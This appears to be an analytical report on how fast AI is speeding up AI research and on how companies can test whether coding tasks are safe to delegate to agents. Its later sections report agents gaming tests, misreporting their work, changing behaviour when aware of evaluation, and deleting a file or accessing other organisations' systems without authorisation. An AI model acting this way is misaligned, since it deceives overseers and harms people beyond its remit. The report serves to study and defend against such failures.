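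They stress that this is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, but AI's help with research directly speeds up only algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms normally contribute two units of progress a year and larger training runs contribute one. To double the total from three to six while training runs still contribute one, algorithms have to contribute five, which is 2.5 times their normal rate.

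Researchers' work is in turn only one ingredient of better algorithms, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula that gives the two equal weight:

algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

If compute follows its previous trend, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast therefore takes about 6 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty in each step.

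Under the same assumptions, the two meanings of "1.7 times" differ greatly. If staff were 1.7 times as productive, algorithmic progress would be √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast, and the total would rise from 3 units to 3.6, a gain of 20%. To raise the total by 70%, staff would have to be about 4.2 times as productive.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also uses a demanding definition of "productive". It describes a fourfold gain as one that Anthropic would willingly trade for staff who worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less than this speedup, because they would have to coordinate.

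Cotra thinks today's gain may need to be about tenfold, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. This roughly matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is weak support, because Cotra's figure is very uncertain and people tend to overstate their own gains in surveys.

### The case for extrapolating

If AI already speeds up AI research, the effect could compound, because better models help researchers produce the next models sooner. Cotra's most naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

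We can see how that could happen by measuring progress in "old years", the amount Anthropic used to make in 12 months. At double the pace, the next old year takes six months. If each old year of progress then doubles the pace again, the following ones take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, and the total never exceeds 12 months, however many there are. But if each old year makes the pace only 20% faster, the next three take 6, 5 and about 4 months, and Anthropic completes little more than two in the coming year. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and a single year of faster progress isn't enough to determine that.

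Lifland and colleagues extend recent trends in several ways to forecast when AI researchers will become superhuman. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| What they extend | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
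| Productivity gains that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's chart of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Gains in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's report, even the most bullish author gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

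The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself. If AI's true contribution were much smaller, several of the dates would move together. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in the fastest version of the group's own model. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, but such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially as its authors would accept a speed-up of 1.3.

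### The case against

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR credits AI with too much. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, a sensible laboratory will also give them about three times as much computing power for experiments, because they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, much like Cotra's, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. When both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Dividing METR's 80% in this way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra computing power. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times.

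METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because a laboratory can keep its training runs on the old trend while using much more compute for experiments. However, Tadepalli's calculation assumes that extra compute remains just as easy to get. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarises the argument by saying that the full 80% could be credited to AI only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

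AI could also be credited with the extra compute, because Anthropic would not have bought it for slower researchers. That is a fair account of the past year but doesn't help much with forecasting. If acceleration needs experiment compute to grow in step with productivity, it can last only as long as the company keeps finding chips. According to Barlark, METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute in the next 12 months.

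O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, takes the more pessimistic view that faster researchers will mostly lengthen the queue for hardware. Whether that happens depends on how well labour can replace compute. In Cotra's formula, ten times the labour always gives about three times the algorithmic progress. But if every idea needs its own test of a fixed size, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully occupied, just as extra code adds nothing once reviewers are fully occupied.

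Ideas may also run out faster than AI speeds up the search for them. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because human staff numbers can't rise any faster than before. METR treats the 18 months or so after the 2024 acceleration as one steady trend, so that acceleration raised the pace once and didn't compound. The current acceleration could turn out differently if AI now contributes to its own improvement, but a single step up followed by steady progress would also fit the public data.

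Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure, and the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. *When AI builds itself* reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, so even if progress on such tasks speeds up, progress towards a superhuman researcher may be slower than the index suggests.

I would not dismiss a 2027 arrival on these grounds.

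They are reasons to treat the date as uncertain, because the public evidence is much stronger for faster progress than for progress that keeps accelerating.

### Why one study found a bottleneck and the other did not

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can lose most of the gain from extra code to slow steps in its work and still speed up. Chen and Stratton asked how much of the extra code had become finished work, while METR asked whether anything obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

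Anthropic probably loses most of the gain in its staff's productivity. Even if they really are ten or twelve times as productive, the company's progress has only doubled. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, 23% more pull requests led to at most 12% more finished work. In both cases, a large gain in one kind of work led to a smaller gain in the result the organisation cares about.

Research also tolerates more failed attempts than the ticket company's work does. Every change to how the company charges cards has to be right, so someone has to check each one. A researcher can try 50 ways to train a model and keep the best. The 49 failures use computing power but harm no customer, and the researcher can often spot them from a benchmark score without anyone reading the code. Missed failures are therefore rarer and do less damage, so under the delegation rule more of the work can go ahead without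 a careful human review.

Anthropic also had more reason to reorganise. A firm can let its review queue grow a little if its engineers write 30% more code, but it has to change how it reviews if they merge eight times as much. Anthropic's staff had stronger models, some of them unreleased, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. Demand may matter too, because an AI laboratory can use almost any improvement to its models, while the ticket company's customers want only a limited number of new features.

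Some of the contrast may come from the methods. Chen and Stratton compared firms with other firms over the same months, which removes the effect of changes common to all of them. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so anything else that changed after October 2025 could have affected its estimate. Because Anthropic removed the details of METR's work on bottlenecks, outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR looked for them or what it found. Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing quarterly figures for how long finished code waits for review and how long planned experiments wait for chips. If those waits were growing while the pace of progress held steady, they would show where the next bottleneck was forming.

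## Errors in delegated work and how to test whether a class of tasks is safe to hand over

A company can shorten a long review queue by checking agents' work less thoroughly. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agents fail and how many of those failures nobody notices.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Automatic tests are the easiest check to run, but they miss many problems. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's early-2025 trial. It passed all of the original developer's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the task correctly. The staff estimated that fixing a change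 that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

In a follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes without telling the maintainers which were which. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's taste. Even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

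Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. A style fault needs some tidying up, but a fix that passes the tests without working can reach customers. The pass rate rose a great deal from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and failed at their main purpose.

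The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. But newer models still produce work that passes tests but has serious faults. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passed the functional tests on 59.8% of 200 real coding tasks and the security tests on only 19.0%, so at least two-thirds of its working solutions were insecure. An engineer who only checked that the code worked would have missed these faults. Compagna's employer sells security software and has an interest in such findings.

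### Gaming the test and misreporting the work

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

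Rates of cheating vary widely between models. The security firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios where they could tamper with the scoring or cross a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

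Cheating rates also differ between tests of the same model. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, had only one confirmed case on Endor Labs' coding benchmark, where Opus 5 had 38. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will cheat on a company's own tasks.

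The wording of a task also affects how a model behaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that the task would measure "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program it found on the computer in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", it played unaided in all five attempts and lost. Hoang argues that the first instruction was ambiguous, which seems fair, though an honest report would still have mentioned the program. Explicit rules don't always work this well. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that on coding problems with no valid solution, an instruction not to cheat reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate only from 37.5% to 20.0%.

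False reports are especially harmful because engineers use an agent's report to decide what to check. Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to flag it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in mid-2026, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

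All these rates come from tests, and some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In one of peralice's environments, a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A company that wants to know how an agent behaves at work should therefore test it on tasks that look like ordinary work.

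### How developers check agents' work

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the work. They compared the drawings with an older framework for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots, and identified seven stages of supervision. Each stage affects the effort of delegating differently.

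| Stage | What the developer does | Effect on the cost of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria for success | Time spent specifying |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work and corrects it | Time spent checking |
| Wait | Does something else | None |
| Review | Compares the result with what she wanted | Time spent checking |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to change | Another attempt, with another check |
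| Manual Fix | Makes the correction herself | Part of the time the job takes by hand |
| Update Assets | Writes down guidance for future tasks | Less specifying next time |

Developers often review and correct delegated work several times, because each correction leads to another review. An engineer who counts only her first instruction and her last check will underestimate how much work delegation takes.

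Park and colleagues then examined 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Developers struggled to keep agents to the plan, to get good code rather than just working code, and to understand code they hadn't written. Many put more effort into planning so they could check less later. One specified "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". Others had a second model criticise the first one's plan until the two agreed, which helps only if the models make different mistakes.

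The study describes where developers' effort goes but doesn't measure how many failures they catch. It also draws on the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the typical developer may supervise much less.

People might also check less carefully once they are used to agents. Awan (2026) looked for this among 669 developers in 103 code repositories, before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes them to wider trends. The main change linked to agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Testing also improved slightly.

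This suggests that agents didn't cause the looser review, but developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace in the repository, and agents may have written many of the longer descriptions. Looser review lets more failures through whatever its cause. Chen and Stratton found that reviews at firms took longer after agents arrived, so the trend isn't universal.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

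The engineer can recognise a bad fix to the booking code partly because she has fixed similar faults herself. If agents do all of that work, she may lose this skill, and new colleagues may never learn it.

The best evidence concerns learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. Those with AI scored lower on average on a quiz afterwards. Among them, people who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have asked more questions.

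Yao also recounts an experiment in high-school mathematics that compared versions of ChatGPT. The ordinary version raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record AI use, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among those who took up programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, users whose signs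 increased more tended to have higher team scores, though this could be chance.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but people who solve problems at the first attempt may differ in many other ways, so these results are weaker evidence than the experiments.

Less is known about people who are already skilled. After a group of endoscopists began using AI to find growths in the bowel, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant, however, still worked faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Yao cites both results, neither of which concerns code. The endoscopists' task is closer to an engineer's review, because both require noticing something that is easy to miss.

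A similar loss could make delegation slower than working by hand. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour bugs, specifying and checking take 30 minutes, and a missed failure leads to 20 hours of extra work. If the share of failures the engineer catches fell from 80% to 63%, the same proportional drop as in the endoscopists' detection rate, the expected time per bug would rise from 97 minutes to 134, which is longer than the two hours she would need to fix it herself. Fixing some bugs by hand would keep her in practice, and a company could check whether that is enough by measuring her catch rate from time to time.

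### Drawing the boundary for one class of tasks

A company can use this evidence to test whether it should hand over a particular class of tasks. Most of the techniques are old, but the value of combining them into one procedure still has to be shown in practice.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Define the class of tasks | Synthesis |
| Draw a random sample | Established in statistics |
| Measure success by blind expert review | Established in research |
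| Measure the catch rate separately | Planting faults is established in software testing; using them to score people who review agents is synthesis |
| Price a missed failure | Established in risk management |
| Set a threshold that allows for uncertainty | Synthesis |
| Repeat at each release | Established for automatic tests; synthesis for the catch rate |

To define a class of tasks to test, the ticket company might choose faults in how its website displays bookings, limited to those where the code has automatic tests and the fix doesn't touch payments or stored customer data. The engineer must be able to recognise such a task before the agent starts, or she could exclude failures afterwards by deciding they were outside the class. The definition should also specify the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, since rewording the instructions can change the agent's behaviour as much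 as it did in Hoang's chess games.

The company draws 100 reports at random from last year's faults in this class, including ones the engineer would never have given to an agent. Her logs can't replace this sample because they contain only the tasks she chose to hand over. For each report, the agent works on a copy of the code from before the fault was fixed, with no access to the fix. METR had to discard several runs because the agent had found the human solution online.

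**The test should measure success and detection separately.** To measure the success rate, a colleague examines each result thoroughly without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it. The results should include some past human fixes, as in METR's study, so that the agent isn't blamed for a reviewer's strictness. The catch rate is the share of the agent's failures that the engineer notices in her usual 15-minute check.

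A good agent fails too rarely for its own failures to give a precise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If it fails 10 times in 100 and she catches 8, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The company can narrow the range by adding changes with known faults to her ordinary queue. These should preferably be real agent failures, because invented ones may be easier to spot. If she catches 80 of 100 planted faults, the range is 71% to 87%. The company should add them slowly, since someone who finds a fault in every second change will look harder than usual.

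Past incidents are a reasonable guide to the cost of a missed failure. The estimate should include refunds, lost customers and the time colleagues spend cleaning up, as well as the engineer's own time.

The company can set a threshold by putting these numbers into the delegation rule, using the pessimistic end of each range. With a catch rate of 71% and a 20-hour loss, the agent has to succeed on at least 79% of two-hour tasks. If it succeeded on 90 of 100, its true success rate is probably at least 82%, and the company can hand over the class. If it succeeded on 27 of 30, the observed rate is also 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 73%, so the company should test the agent on more tasks first.

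### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Some tasks need a much lower failure rate. If an agent fails with probability f on each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a model completes 300 trial tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

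| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An agent that fails half as often as the company allows will usually still fail at least once in 300 trials. The company can plan for this by running more trials and allowing one failure in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, with the same confidence. But it has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because an engineer who keeps adding trials until the agent passes will eventually approve a bad agent.

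The trials also have to be different tasks. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time and completed others every time, so running 30 tasks ten times each gives much less information than running 300 tasks once each.

How much a perfect record proves also depends on how well people look for failures. If the examiner catches 80% of them, 300 trials with no failures found show only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. With the 9% catch rate that Huang and colleagues estimated for one clinician, the limit would be 11%.

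Thoroughly examining 300 trials at an hour each takes one person seven and a half working weeks. That may be worthwhile for a class of tasks the company handles thousands of times a year, but for rarer tasks it will often take less time to keep checking each result.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose an agent deletes the customer database once in 10,000 tasks, and the damage takes 20,000 hours of work to repair. That adds an average of two hours to every task, as long as an engineer would need to fix a typical bug herself. A test of 300 trials would have only a 3% chance of revealing the failure. A team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out such a rate.

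Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real failures of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. Its first search missed the fourth.

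Such failures can be much more common under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Internet access was deliberately enabled for the test, and the usual safeguards were off. So a low failure rate under one set of permissions doesn't justify giving the agent broader permissions.

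Limiting the damage from rare and severe failures is more practical than measuring their rate. The ticket company can give the agent a copy of the database, let it delete only files it created, and keep backups that it can't reach. A person can approve anything irreversible, such as a payment to a customer. Security engineers have long used these measures against human mistakes and break-ins. The computer system has to enforce them, because an agent may ignore or misread a written rule. Someone should also test that the barriers work, because in Anthropic's four incidents everyone wrongly believed there was a barrier.

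### Testing again at each release

A new model will usually succeed on most, but not necessarily all, of the tasks its predecessor could do. It may interpret the same instructions differently, or do worse with guidance the engineer wrote to correct the old model's habits. The supplier can also change a model without renaming it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the outage.

A higher average can hide these losses. Suppose the old model completes 90 of the 100 sampled tasks and the new one 95. Three of the new model's five failures might be on tasks the old one always got right, which are the tasks the engineer has learned to check least. The company should therefore compare the two models task by task.

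New models arrive so often that a full test each time would be impractical for most companies. A company can instead run the new model on the same 100 tasks, closely examine those where its result differs from the old model's, and add a few dozen recent tasks that are new to both. It also needs to retest the engineer's catch rate on some of the new model's failures, because her skill at spotting the old model's mistakes may not carry over. Until the new model passes, the company can keep using the old one for that class of tasks, if the supplier still offers it.
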